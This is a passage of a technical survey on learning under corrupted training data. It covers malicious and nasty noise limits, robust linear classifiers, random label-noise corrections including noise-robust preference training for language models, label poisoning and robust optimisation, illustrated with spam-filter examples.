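Better search methods may not let a learner come close to the limit in a reasonable time. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) note in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* that finding the linear classifier with the fewest disagreements in noisy data is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Kearns and Li found similar evidence for rules that require several conditions to hold at once. An efficient algorithm that came close to the limit using such rules would also improve on the best approximation then known for set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

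Some classes are easy to learn despite corruption, such as rules in which the right label depends only on how many of 100 warning signs a message shows. The algorithm can count the spam and legitimate messages at each number of signs and choose the majority label for that number. Kearns and Li proved that this tolerates any corruption rate up to ε/8, which is within a constant factor of the limit. But the algorithm needs examples of both spam and legitimate mail. For a 10% error target, it tolerates 1.25% corruption, whereas no algorithm that learns from spam alone can tolerate much more than 0.1%.

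They also gave a method that makes any efficient algorithm somewhat robust. If the algorithm needs s clean examples, the designer runs it many times on fresh batches of s and keeps the result that agrees best with further data. The method tolerates a corruption rate of order (ln s)/s. For s = 1,000 that is about 0.7%, so a typical batch contains about seven bad examples, but roughly one batch in a thousand contains none. The algorithm needs only one clean batch to produce a good rule, and the final comparison is enough to identify a good one. For linear classifiers with d features, the method tolerates a rate of about ε/d whatever the distribution of inputs. With 10,000 features and a 10% error target, that is about one bad example in 100,000.

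### Linear classifiers

Researchers got better rates for linear classifiers by making assumptions about the clean inputs. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, began with inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional ball. If such data has no noise, a very simple method works. It multiplies each input by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results to get a vector that points roughly in the direction of the true weights.

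An adversary does the most damage to this average when all its examples shift it in the same direction, but this also makes the data vary unusually widely in that direction. The 2009 algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variation is suspiciously large, it deletes the examples that lie far out in that direction, then repeats until no direction has suspiciously large variation. With a large enough sample, it deletes many more corrupted examples than clean ones, and the remaining corrupted examples are too scattered to move the average far. The remaining error grows roughly with the square root of η, so the algorithm can tolerate a corruption rate of about ε² divided by a logarithm.

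Klivans and colleagues extended the method to isotropic log-concave distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian and uniform distributions over many convex shapes. Log-concave distributions have a single peak and thin tails, and "isotropic" means that the features are centred on zero, uncorrelated and equally variable. On such data the averaging classifier may do only slightly better than guessing, so the algorithm combines many weak classifiers, each trained on a reweighted version of the data. Reweighting can give the corrupted examples more influence, which reduces the tolerable corruption rate by another factor of ε.

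Awasthi and colleagues removed these losses. Their algorithm minimises the hinge loss, a training loss that grows as an example falls further on the wrong side of the boundary. Minimising this loss alone tolerates a rate of only about ε²/√d, because the adversary can place all its examples directly opposite the true direction. The algorithm therefore works in stages. At each stage it keeps only the examples in a narrow band around the current classifier's boundary, gives less weight to outliers and trains again. It can ignore examples outside the band because the classifiers still under consideration hardly differ there. Each stage cuts the error by a constant factor, and the band then narrows.

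| Method | Assumption about clean inputs | Tolerable η, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated small batches (Kearns and Li) | None | ε/d, ignoring logarithms |
| Averaging | Evenly spread | ε/√d |
| Averaging without near-duplicates | Evenly spread | ε/(d log(d/ε))^¼ |
| Removal of outliers, then averaging (Klivans and colleagues) | Evenly spread | ε²/log(d/ε) |
| The same with reweighting (Klivans and colleagues) | Isotropic log-concave | ε³/log²(d/ε) |
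| Training in narrowing bands (Awasthi and colleagues) | Isotropic log-concave | ε |

These formulas describe how the rates scale, and the unspecified constants could change the comparison for a real problem. With 10,000 features, a 10% error target and every constant set to 1, the 2009 method for evenly spread inputs tolerates about 0.09% corruption, while the older method that removes near-duplicates tolerates about 0.5%. With the same error target and constants, the 2009 method is better only above roughly 90 million features. Awasthi and colleagues' method tolerates more corruption than either in all these cases, and no algorithm can improve on its rate by more than a constant factor, even on evenly spread data.

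The assumptions matter as much as the rates. The algorithms of Klivans and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues assume that the data follow a log-concave distribution and that the boundary passes through the origin. Word counts in email fit the first assumption poorly because they are mostly zero with occasional large values. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) reports a tolerance that does not shrink with the error target. The Kearns–Li limit rules this out for arbitrary data, so such a result has to depend on stronger conditions.

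Progress on nasty noise has been more recent. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) gives efficient algorithms for any class of rules that simple polynomials can approximate, on a broad family of distributions. Their error is about 2η. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, September 2026) reduced this to η plus a small excess, which is the best possible. Its algorithm needs clean unlabelled inputs for reference.

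"Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial in d, the number of features. For linear classifiers on Gaussian data, the running time is d raised to a power of about 1/ε², where ε is now the excess error. An excess of 10 percentage points gives an exponent of around 100, so the guarantee would be of no practical use even with ten features.

### Malicious against nasty noise

Efficient algorithms that have to work for every distribution of inputs can tolerate nasty noise at the same rate as malicious noise, but at some cost in error. The first version of the proof by Blanc and colleagues, from November 2025, put that cost at a 1% relative increase. The revision of February 2026 corrects this. An error of ε under malicious noise becomes about

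1.01 × (ε(1 − η) + η)

under nasty noise. With η at 5%, an error of 6% becomes 10.8%.

The added η comes from the genuine examples that a nasty adversary removes. The algorithm can handle the changed distribution, but its guarantee covers only the remaining examples, so it may be wrong about everything the adversary removed. Blanc later proved that no general conversion can avoid this extra error, even with random answers.

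For algorithms designed for one known distribution, the gap between the tolerable rates can be arbitrarily large. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof uses a learning problem with two kinds of input. The labels of the first kind encode a secret key using many 0s and few 1s. The key determines the labels of the second kind, which look like coin tosses to anyone without it.

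A nasty adversary replaces the few examples that show a 1 with examples that show a 0. The data then looks the same whatever the key is, and no efficient algorithm can label new inputs with even 51% accuracy. A malicious adversary cannot remove the 1s and can only add copies that contradict them. The contradictions show which parts of the key are unreliable, and the code lets an algorithm narrow the key down to a short list even when many parts are missing. The algorithm then tests each candidate on the second kind of input.

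This algorithm succeeds because it uses the contradictions. Many simpler algorithms ignore them. Their output doesn't change when the same input is added twice, once with each label. In plain averaging, for example, a message labelled +1 and an identical one labelled −1 add up to zero.

For algorithms that ignore contradictions, nasty noise is at most about twice as powerful as malicious noise. A nasty adversary can replace a genuine email with a false one in a single change. A malicious adversary can get the same effect with two additions, one that cancels the genuine email by contradicting it and one that supplies the false email. So if such an algorithm withstands malicious noise at 10%, some efficient algorithm withstands nasty noise at any rate below 5%. Blanc and colleagues proved that the factor of two is unavoidable, again assuming one-way functions exist. They leave open whether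 using contradictions helps an algorithm on any natural problem.

### Applying the limits to a real dataset

A designer can use the Kearns–Li formula to check whether a target error rate is realistic. If an audit suggests that η could be as high as 10%, no filter with fixed answers can guarantee an error below 11.1% against malicious noise. A designer who needs 5% therefore needs cleaner data or tighter control over who can submit it, since a better algorithm cannot close the gap. The target should also leave some margin, because the number of examples required rises steeply near the limit.

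Outside information can break the tie that the proof depends on. In the newsletter example, the same message appears equally often with each label. The designer can see the conflict but can't resolve it from the data alone. One correct label from a trusted person would settle it, so checking the inputs with the most contradictory labels is a good use of limited human review. A nasty adversary can avoid leaving contradictions. A trusted sample of unlabelled mail is then more useful, because it may show that some kinds of message are too rare or too common in the training data.

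The limits are a poor guide to how much harm a particular set of accidental errors will do. They describe the worst adversary and the worst distribution together, and Diochnos notes that proofs of such limits often rely on artificial distributions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emails have wrong labels, scattered at random, and 50 are copies of the newsletter. On average only two or three copies have the wrong label, and the majority label is almost certain to be right. A filter trained on these emails could have an error far below 5%, although the corruption rate is slightly above the limit for a 5% error target. To find out, the designer has to test the filter on emails whose labels are known to be correct.

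## Learning when labels are wrong at random

Random label noise, in which each label is flipped independently, is the mildest of the six models. The Kearns–Li limit does not apply to it, and a learner with enough examples can reach any error target if the noise rate η is below one half. Angluin and Laird proved this for any finite set of rules in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988).

### Why more data is enough

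Their method is the familiar one of picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Suppose a rule is wrong about a fraction d of clean emails. It disagrees with a training label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label is wrong, so its expected rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. A rule whose error exceeds the target ε disagrees with an additional fraction of at least ε(1 − 2η). This gap narrows as η approaches one half, but a large enough sample will reveal it for any η below one half. At one half, the labels are random and contain no information about the true rule.

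For N rules and a failure probability δ, the proof asks for

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. Take the million or so blacklists that a designer can make from 20 candidate words, with a 10% error target and a 1% chance of failure. The formula gives about 10,600 emails when η is 20%, 96,000 when it is 40% and 383,000 when it is 45%. With clean labels, 185 would do.

The designer doesn't need to know η in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate in the class is an estimate of it. The true rule is expected to disagree with a fraction η of the labels, and every other rule with at least that many. Finding the best rule is still hard. Angluin and Laird proved it NP-complete even for rules that only require several conditions to hold at once.

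### Learning from averages

A single wrong label can make a fast algorithm designed for clean data fail. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, describes an algorithm for learning rules that require every feature on a list. Applied to spam filtering, it starts by requiring every possible warning sign, then drops any sign that is missing from a message labelled as spam. If one legitimate email with none of the signs were mislabelled as spam, the algorithm would drop them all.

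Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, avoided this by allowing the algorithm to ask only for proportions, such as the share of emails that contain the word "prize" and are spam. Random flips distort a proportion in a predictable way, so the designer can undo the distortion. If s is the true share of spam among the "prize" emails and q is the share labelled as spam, then

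q = (1 − η)s + η(1 − s), so s = (q − η)/(1 − 2η).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 emails contain "prize", 136 of those are labelled "spam", and η is 20%. Then q, the share labelled spam, is 0.68, and s, the share that really is spam, is 0.48/0.6, or 0.8. So about 160 of the 200 emails are spam. With 20% of labels wrong, 128 of those 160 keep their spam label and 8 of the 40 legitimate emails are wrongly labelled spam, which adds up to the 136 observed.

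Kearns proved that any efficient algorithm that learns only from the proportions of examples with given properties can be converted into one that tolerates random label noise at any rate η below one half. The number of examples it needs grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 100 when η is 45%. If η is unknown, the designer can run the algorithm with several guesses and keep the rule that agrees best with the noisy labels. Nearly every class of rules then known to be efficiently learnable had an algorithm of this type. The notable exception was parity, where the label depends on whether an odd or even number of certain features are present. Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm can learn parity from proportions alone.

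### Correcting the loss

Most training minimises a loss and doesn't ask for proportions, but the same idea applies. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to replace any loss with one whose average over the random flips equals the original loss on the true label. They allow the two flip rates to differ. Let η₊ be the probability that a spam email gets the label "legitimate", and η₋ the probability of the reverse. For a given email, let L₊ be the model's loss if the label is "spam" and L₋ its loss if the label is "legitimate". The corrected losses C₊ and C₋ have to satisfy

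(1 − η₊)C₊ + η₊C₋ = L₊

η₋C₊ + (1 − η₋)C₋ = L₋.

The first equation covers emails that are really spam, and the second those that are really legitimate. Solving the pair gives

C₊ = ((1 − η₋)L₊ − η₊L₋) / (1 − η₊ − η₋)

and the same formula with the signs exchanged for C₋.

Suppose both flip rates are 0.2 and the email's true label is spam, with a loss of 0.5 for the true label and 1.5 for the wrong one. If the recorded label is correct, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5)/0.6, or about 0.167. If the label has flipped, it is (0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5)/0.6, or about 1.833. The average under the noise is 0.8 × 0.167 + 0.2 × 1.833, which equals the true label's loss of 0.5. Without the correction, the average would be 0.7.

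Unequal flip rates cause errors that more data does not correct. Suppose annotators miss 40% of the spam but never mislabel legitimate mail. A filter that fits these labels as well as possible will block a message only if its true probability of being spam is above 83%, rather than the correct 50%. Natarajan and colleagues proved that simply reweighting the mistakes also fixes this. In the example, the designer counts a mistake on an email labelled "spam" 7/3 times as heavily as one on an email labelled "legitimate". Practitioners already used such weights, and the proof explained why they worked. In 2013 tests on an artificial dataset, the two methods kept accuracy above 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted.

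The correction increases variance. In the worked example, a flip changes the corrected loss by 1.67, although the original losses differ by only 1. With flip rates of 0.4, the corrected losses are −1.5 and 3.5. Their average over the random flips is still 0.5, but estimating it with the same precision takes 13.5 times as many examples as in the worked example, and about 1,400 times as many with flip rates of 0.49. Negative losses are also a hazard for large models. With the logistic loss, a common choice for classifiers, the corrected loss on an example falls without limit as the model grows more confident in that example's given label. A model flexible enough to memorise all its training labels, including the wrong ones, can therefore drive the corrected loss down indefinitely by doing so.

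### Estimating the flip rates

A designer with some correctly labelled emails can count the flips directly. Without them, the designer usually looks for anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to one class. If an email is certainly spam, the probability that it is labelled "legitimate" equals η₊. The designer trains a model to predict the noisy labels and finds the email with the highest predicted probability of being labelled "spam". If that probability is 0.78, the estimate of η₊ is 0.22.

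This makes the estimate depend on one prediction for one email, and neural networks are often badly wrong about probabilities. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out that the error in such predictions can shrink very slowly as the dataset grows when each example has many features (*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*). By the standard formula, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data when there are ten features and the relationship between features and labels is fairly smooth.

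De Juan and colleagues use a group of emails instead of a single one. For each class, their method trains a model to select the examples most likely to carry that label, subject to a minimum group size. It then applies the model to data held back from training and counts the labels in the selected group. The sampling error falls with the square root of the group's size, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Emails in the group that belong to the other class add a bias that remains as the sampling error shrinks. A smaller group is usually purer but gives a noisier count. In tests on images of letters and digits, the method's error kept falling as the data grew, while that of the anchor-point method levelled off. As far as de Juan and colleagues know, theirs is the first estimator of these rates with a guarantee for a finite sample. It requires separate models for each class and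 may work poorly for rare classes.

The effect of a wrong estimate depends on whether labels are equally likely to flip in both directions. If they are, and the loss counts mistakes, the error rescales every rule's score but doesn't change their ranking. If the rates are unequal, a wrong estimate gives the filter the wrong threshold. For example, if the designer assumes 20% in each direction when annotators really miss 40% of the spam and make no other mistakes, the reweighting has no effect, and the filter still flags a message only when it is at least 83% likely to be spam.

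### Alternatives to correction

Some losses need no estimate at all when flips are equally likely in both directions. A loss is called symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant K. If L is the loss on the true label, the average under random flips is

(1 − η)L + η(K − L) = (1 − 2η)L + ηK.

Since η is the same for every example, the model that minimises this average also minimises the loss on clean labels. Two symmetric losses with K = 1 are the count of mistakes and the probability that the model gives to the label other than the recorded one.

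Symmetric losses are harder to train with. Minimising the number of mistakes brings back the NP-complete search. With the probability-based loss, an example that the model gets confidently wrong has little effect on training. This protects against flipped labels but slows learning from difficult examples whose labels are correct. The only symmetric losses that are convex, and so easy to minimise for linear classifiers, are straight lines. If the size of the weights is fixed, minimising one gives the plain averaging classifier, whose accuracy depends on how evenly the inputs are spread.

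Another technique is to look for the wrong labels. In one version, called confident learning, the designer splits the data into parts and predicts the label of each email with a model trained on the other parts, so that no model checks a label it was trained on. The designer then averages the predicted spam probability over all emails labelled "spam". An email labelled "legitimate" counts as a likely error if its spam probability is above that average, for example 0.93 when the average is 0.8. A person can check the flagged emails, and the number flagged in each direction gives another estimate of the flip rates. The method depends on the model being right where the label is wrong. It will miss a mistake that annotators make consistently, because the model learns that mistake too, and it may flag correct labels on unusual emails.

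Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, proposed a correction for the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Its training algorithm uses a kernel matrix, a table Kᵢⱼ of the similarity between every two examples. Labels, recorded as +1 or −1, enter only through the products yᵢyⱼKᵢⱼ. If labels flip independently with probability η, the average of yᵢyⱼ for two different examples is its true value multiplied by (1 − 2η)², whereas the product of a label with itself is always 1. The correction uses these averages, so at η = 20% it multiplies every entry off the diagonal by 0.36 and leaves the diagonal unchanged. This penalises reliance on a few examples, so the machine spreads the weight over more of them and each wrong label has less effect. The paper considers an adversary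 who tampers with the labels, but the factor of (1 − 2η)² is correct only if the flips are independent.

### Noisy preferences in language models

These ideas are now used most actively in training language models on human preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same request and mark the better one. Developers may use the marks to train a reward model, whose scores guide further training, or train the language model on the pairs directly, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that between 20% and 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy.

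Both methods usually assume that the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference Δ between the two scores:

σ(Δ) = e^Δ/(1 + e^Δ).

Ordinary training minimises −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the score of the marked response minus that of the other. If a fraction η of the marks are flipped, the probability of the observed mark is really (1 − η)σ(Δ) + ησ(−Δ). Putting that into the logarithm and dropping a constant gives the loss that Wang and colleagues propose,

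−log((e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)), with a = η/(1 − η).

In practice, the two losses differ most on pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the annotator. At Δ = −5, the ordinary loss has a gradient with respect to Δ of magnitude 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. With η at 20%, the corrected loss has a gradient of magnitude about 0.02, because the label on such a pair is more likely to be wrong than right.

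Wang and colleagues trained small models on a dataset of dialogues and another of summaries, after flipping some of the labels at random. GPT-5 then compared each model's responses with those the same model gave before preference training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by a Llama model with 3 billion parameters after training. rDPO is an earlier method that applies the correction of Natarajan and colleagues to DPO, and Dr.DPO is another loss designed to resist noise.

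| Method | Dialogue: no added flips | 20% | 40% | Summaries: no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| New loss | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

All three robust methods lose much less than ordinary DPO as flips increase, and the differences among them are far smaller than the gap between them and DPO. The new loss also did best on a third dataset with models of 8 billion parameters and no added flips. But the added flips are independent and equally likely for every pair, as the corrections assume. The columns without added flips are better evidence of how the methods handle human error, although a gain there could have other causes.

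Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating η does no harm with their loss, so a developer can choose a cautious value. The proof assumes that each pair has one response that everyone would prefer if nobody made mistakes. The result fails where people really disagree, because the correction treats minority opinions as errors. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A, 30% prefer B, and all of them mark the response they prefer. If the developer sets η at 20%, the trained model will estimate the preference for A at 83%. At 30%, the estimate will be 100%.

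### When flips are not independent

Every method so far assumes that the chance of a flipped label depends only on the example's class. Angluin and Laird gave a counterexample with only two kinds of input. In terms of email, suppose all the messages are spam, 90% of them advertisements and 10% fake invoices. Annotators mislabel 48% of the advertisements and 60% of the invoices, so fewer than half of all labels are wrong. The correct rule, which blocks both, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that blocks only advertisements disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will therefore tend to choose the wrong one, and more data makes this more likely.

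A wrong rule can fit the labels better than the correct one even when the overall flip rate is well below one half. If annotators mislabel just 2% of the advertisements but 60% of the invoices, 7.8% of all labels are wrong. The correct rule then disagrees with 7.8% of the labels and the wrong one with 5.8%. Correcting for a flip rate of 7.8% doesn't help, since it leaves the order of the rules unchanged. However, the corrected error of the wrong rule comes out at about −2.4%, which is a warning sign because no real error rate is negative. A designer will see this only if the estimate of the flip rate comes from an audit, since an estimate based on the lowest disagreement rate would be 5.8%, making the corrected error zero.

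Human annotators often make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Wang and colleagues attribute noisy preferences to carelessness, social bias and a lack of professional knowledge. Mistakes from carelessness may be close to random, but an annotator without medical training will make most of their mistakes on medical questions. Wang and colleagues argue that their loss still works if the developer sets η above the highest flip rate of any pair, but that rate has to be below one half. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead uses features of each pair to model the probability that its label was flipped. This removes the assumption of a constant flip rate, but the designer has to choose features that predict where annotators make mistakes.

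Researchers disagree about how much the simpler assumption harms learning. De Juan and colleagues keep it, citing earlier work in which it proved effective even when flip rates varied between examples. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods that estimate flip rates did much worse when the flips depended on the image than when they were uniform. Even with uniform flips, the estimates deteriorated once more than half the labels were wrong. With many classes, the correct label can still be the most common one at that noise level, so the methods failed on data from which learning was still possible in principle. The benchmark is the more relevant evidence for medical images, because people are more likely to mislabel difficult scans.

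An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can concentrate the flips on particular examples. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) studies an attacker who flips the labels of the examples that most affect the classifier's boundary. An attacker could also relabel all 30 fake invoices in the designer's 1,000 emails as legitimate, an overall flip rate of only 3%. Confident learning would probably flag none of them, because the 30 labels agree with one another.

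A random audit can expose the pattern if the designer checks which emails are mislabelled as well as how many. Among 300 of those emails, about nine would be fake invoices with the wrong label. Nine errors on the same scam and none anywhere else would be almost impossible if the flips were independent, even though an overall error rate of 3% looks harmless.

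## Training for the worst case within a set of possible data errors

Corrections for random label noise assume that the inputs are right and that labels flip independently. Robust optimisation assumes neither. The designer describes every dataset that could be the true one, given the recorded data. This collection is the uncertainty set, U. Training then looks for the model f whose highest loss over the set is lowest:

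min over f of [ max over S in U of loss(f, S) ].

If the true dataset is in U, the set of possible datasets, the model's loss on it cannot exceed the maximum found in training, whatever caused the errors. The approach works best under bounded perturbation, where every example may be slightly wrong. Other methods are usually better when a few examples are wildly wrong, because a set large enough to include such errors would also include far too many other datasets.

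### The worst loss on one email

A linear classifier gives an email the score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, x the list of features and b a constant. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The email's margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero for any margin of 1 or more.

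Suppose the weights are (3, 4), an email has a margin of 2, and its recorded features could be off by a distance of up to 0.3. The score changes fastest in the direction of the weights, by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance. The most harmful error therefore lowers the margin by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, to 0.5, and the hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.5. If each input may move by up to δ, the worst hinge loss is

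max(0, 1 − margin + δ‖w‖),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.

This one formula covers all the infinitely many ways an input can move, so worst-case training needs little extra computation. In *Robust Classification*, Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019) timed a version of it on real datasets. Training took 0.36 seconds instead of 0.05 on a dataset of 12,960 examples, and 554 seconds instead of 454 on one of 245,057.

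The result depends on both the size of an error and how the designer measures it. The table applies a limit of 0.3 to the same email under three different measures.

| Limit on the error | Largest fall in margin | Worst hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to all features add up to at most 0.3 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Straight-line distance of at most 0.3 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Each feature changes by at most 0.3 | 0.3 × (3 + 4) = 2.1 | 1.1 |

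Under the last limit, the margin can fall to −0.1, so the classifier could misclassify the email. This limit describes interval data, where the designer knows a lower and an upper bound for each feature. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis studied such data in 2003. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) describes their work as a search for the classifier that performs best in the worst case when the designer knows each data point's position only to within an ellipsoidal region.

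### A shared budget and the support vector machine

If each of 1,000 emails has its own allowance of 0.3, the designer is preparing for all of them to be wrong at once, each in the most harmful direction. Accidental errors hardly ever line up like that. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, instead considered a single budget c for the whole dataset:

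Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c,

where δᵢ is the change to email i. They proved that if no linear classifier can separate the two classes in the training data perfectly, worst-case training under this budget is the same problem as minimising

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖.

This is a form of the ordinary support vector machine. The term c‖w‖ penalises large weights. Practitioners had long used this technique, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training sample. The textbook version penalises the square of ‖w‖, but gives the same classifiers if c is adjusted suitably.

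The proof fixes the weights and bounds how much an adversary with budget c can add to the total loss. Moving email i by δᵢ lowers its margin by at most ‖w‖ × ‖δᵢ‖, and the hinge loss rises by no more than the margin falls. Over the whole dataset, the adversary can therefore add at most c‖w‖.

The adversary can also reach that maximum. No linear classifier separates the data, so any choice of weights misclassifies at least one email. That email already has a positive loss, so each unit of margin it loses adds one unit of loss. If the adversary uses the whole budget to move that email in the most harmful direction, the loss rises by exactly c‖w‖. The worst-case loss therefore equals the penalised loss for every choice of weights, and the two problems have the same solutions.

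If no email is misclassified, the penalty can exceed the loss an adversary can add. Suppose the dataset has only two emails, each with a margin of 2, the weights have length 5 and c is 0.3. The adversary does the most damage by using all of its allowed perturbation on one email, which adds 0.5 to the loss, but the penalty is 1.5. For separable data, the penalised loss is therefore only an upper bound on the worst case. Xu and colleagues note that training data are always separable for some popular versions of the support vector machine, such as those with a Gaussian kernel.

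The shared budget keeps the penalty small. With c = 0.3 and weights of length 5, the adversary can add 1.5 to the total loss of all 1,000 emails, whereas it could add as much as 1,500 if each email had a separate allowance of 0.3. Xu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which regularised classifiers often beat those with separate allowances when the noise was neutral.

The equivalence between worst-case training and regularisation gives designers a new way to choose a penalty. The usual penalty suits errors that are equally large in every direction. If one feature is much noisier than the others, the uncertainty set should be longer in that direction, and the penalty on that feature's weight should be heavier. The equivalence also explains why regularised models do well on new data. Xu and colleagues treat new emails as slightly altered copies of the training emails. As the training set grows,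 almost every new email has a close counterpart with the same label, so the penalised training loss limits the loss on new emails. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that adding worst-case training to a model that is already regularised protects against the same errors twice.

A large enough budget drives all the weights to zero, so the classifier's output no longer depends on its inputs. The average hinge loss is then 1. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and their average inputs are a distance D apart, weights of length ‖w‖ can reduce the average loss by at most ‖w‖D/2, while the penalty adds ‖w‖c/n per email. Once c/n reaches D/2, no choice of weights gives a lower total than zero weights. At that point the adversary can move every email far enough to make the averages of the two classes coincide.

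### Wrong labels and benchmark results

An uncertainty set can include wrong labels too. Bertsimas and colleagues assume that up to Γ of the recorded labels are wrong and train the classifier for the most harmful choice of wrong labels. An email with a margin of 2 has no hinge loss, but if its label is wrong, the margin becomes −2 and the loss 3. The most harmful errors are therefore in the labels that the classifier fits most confidently, so training limits how heavily the classifier relies on any of them. The computation is harder because each label is either flipped or not, with nothing in between. On the dataset of 12,960 examples, training a support vector machine this way took 59 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for ordinary training.

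They first tested these methods on artificial data with 50 points in two clusters and 10 outliers with random labels. Over 2,000 runs, a regularised support vector machine had an average error of 2.64%. Allowing for errors in the features reduced it to 2.52%, in the labels to 2.40% and in both to 2.36%. The difference was larger in bad runs. In the worst tenth of runs, the error was at least 3.94% for the regularised machine and at least 3.33% for the method that allowed for both kinds of error. Allowing for wrong labels helped more than allowing for wrong features, as one would expect when the outliers are randomly labelled.

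They then used 75 real datasets without adding any corruption. They chose δ and Γ by accuracy on held-out data, with zero as an option, so the procedure could select ordinary training. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from allowing for both kinds of error. Depending on the baseline, 13 to 21 of the datasets are "hard", meaning they have many features and low accuracy under ordinary training.

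| Baseline | Gain on hard datasets | Gain on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, no regularisation | 5.3 | −0.2 |
| Support vector machine, regularised | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Logistic regression, no regularisation | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Logistic regression, regularised | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Decision tree | 1.3 | −0.3 |

The 5.3-point gain highlighted in the paper's abstract applies to 21 of the 75 datasets. Over all 75, the average gain for support vector machines is about 1.3 points. Bertsimas and colleagues set the boundary between hard and other datasets by hand, using the same results, which probably inflates the figures for the hard ones.

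Most of the benefit disappears when the baseline is regularised. The remaining gains on hard datasets, 0.5 ± 1.1 and 1.9 ± 1.6 points, could easily be due to chance. (The paper's introduction gives 2.1 and 1.2 points, which does not match its detailed results.) The method that allowed only for errors in the features differed from a regularised support vector machine by just 0.2 ± 0.4 points. This is unsurprising, because the equivalence proved by Xu and colleagues means that the regularised machine is already a worst-case method. These benchmarks give a designer who already uses regularisation little reason to switch without specific evidence of wrong labels.

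Robust optimisation can also address instability, where a small change in the training data produces a very different model. *Stable Classification* (Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov, 2022) applies this approach to four common types of classifier and tests the results on 30 datasets.

### Features that disappear after training

Worst-case training can also prepare a model for changes to its inputs after deployment. Globerson and Roweis assume that the training data are correct but that up to K features of any input may later go missing, which their method represents by setting them to zero. For example, a camera's pixels may fail, or spammers may stop using a telltale word. Because the method assumes correct training data, it does not defend against poisoning, where an attacker corrupts that data.

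Two spam filters score a message that contains "prize", "winner", "claim" and "urgent". The first gives "prize" a weight of 3 and every other word a weight of 0. The second gives each of the four words a weight of 0.75, so the message has a margin of 3 under both filters. If the spammer removes "prize", the margin falls to 0 under the first filter and to 2.25 under the second. Training against the worst deletion therefore favours the second filter.

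For a fixed set of weights, the worst deletion is easy to find because it removes the K features that contribute most to the margin. Finding the best weights is then a standard optimisation problem, but the number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features. In 2006 the method was practical for about 1,000 of each. Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from every example. This assumption is less pessimistic, but they found no efficient way to solve the resulting problem unless K is very small.

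They trained classifiers to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using 50 images of each digit, and randomly deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. As more pixels were deleted, the new method's error rose more slowly than that of a support vector machine. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, the new method did better even when nothing was missing, perhaps because the support vector machine overfitted with only 50 training emails. On 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox, the new method did better until about 20 words were deleted. Beyond that, neither method did better than always guessing the more common class.

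The researchers chose K on held-out data with the same number of deletions as the test data, so these results assume the designer knows roughly how much will go missing. They call the problem a two-player game, but unlike the attackers in game-theoretic defences, the deleter has no costs or aims beyond raising the filter's loss.

### Known averages and spreads

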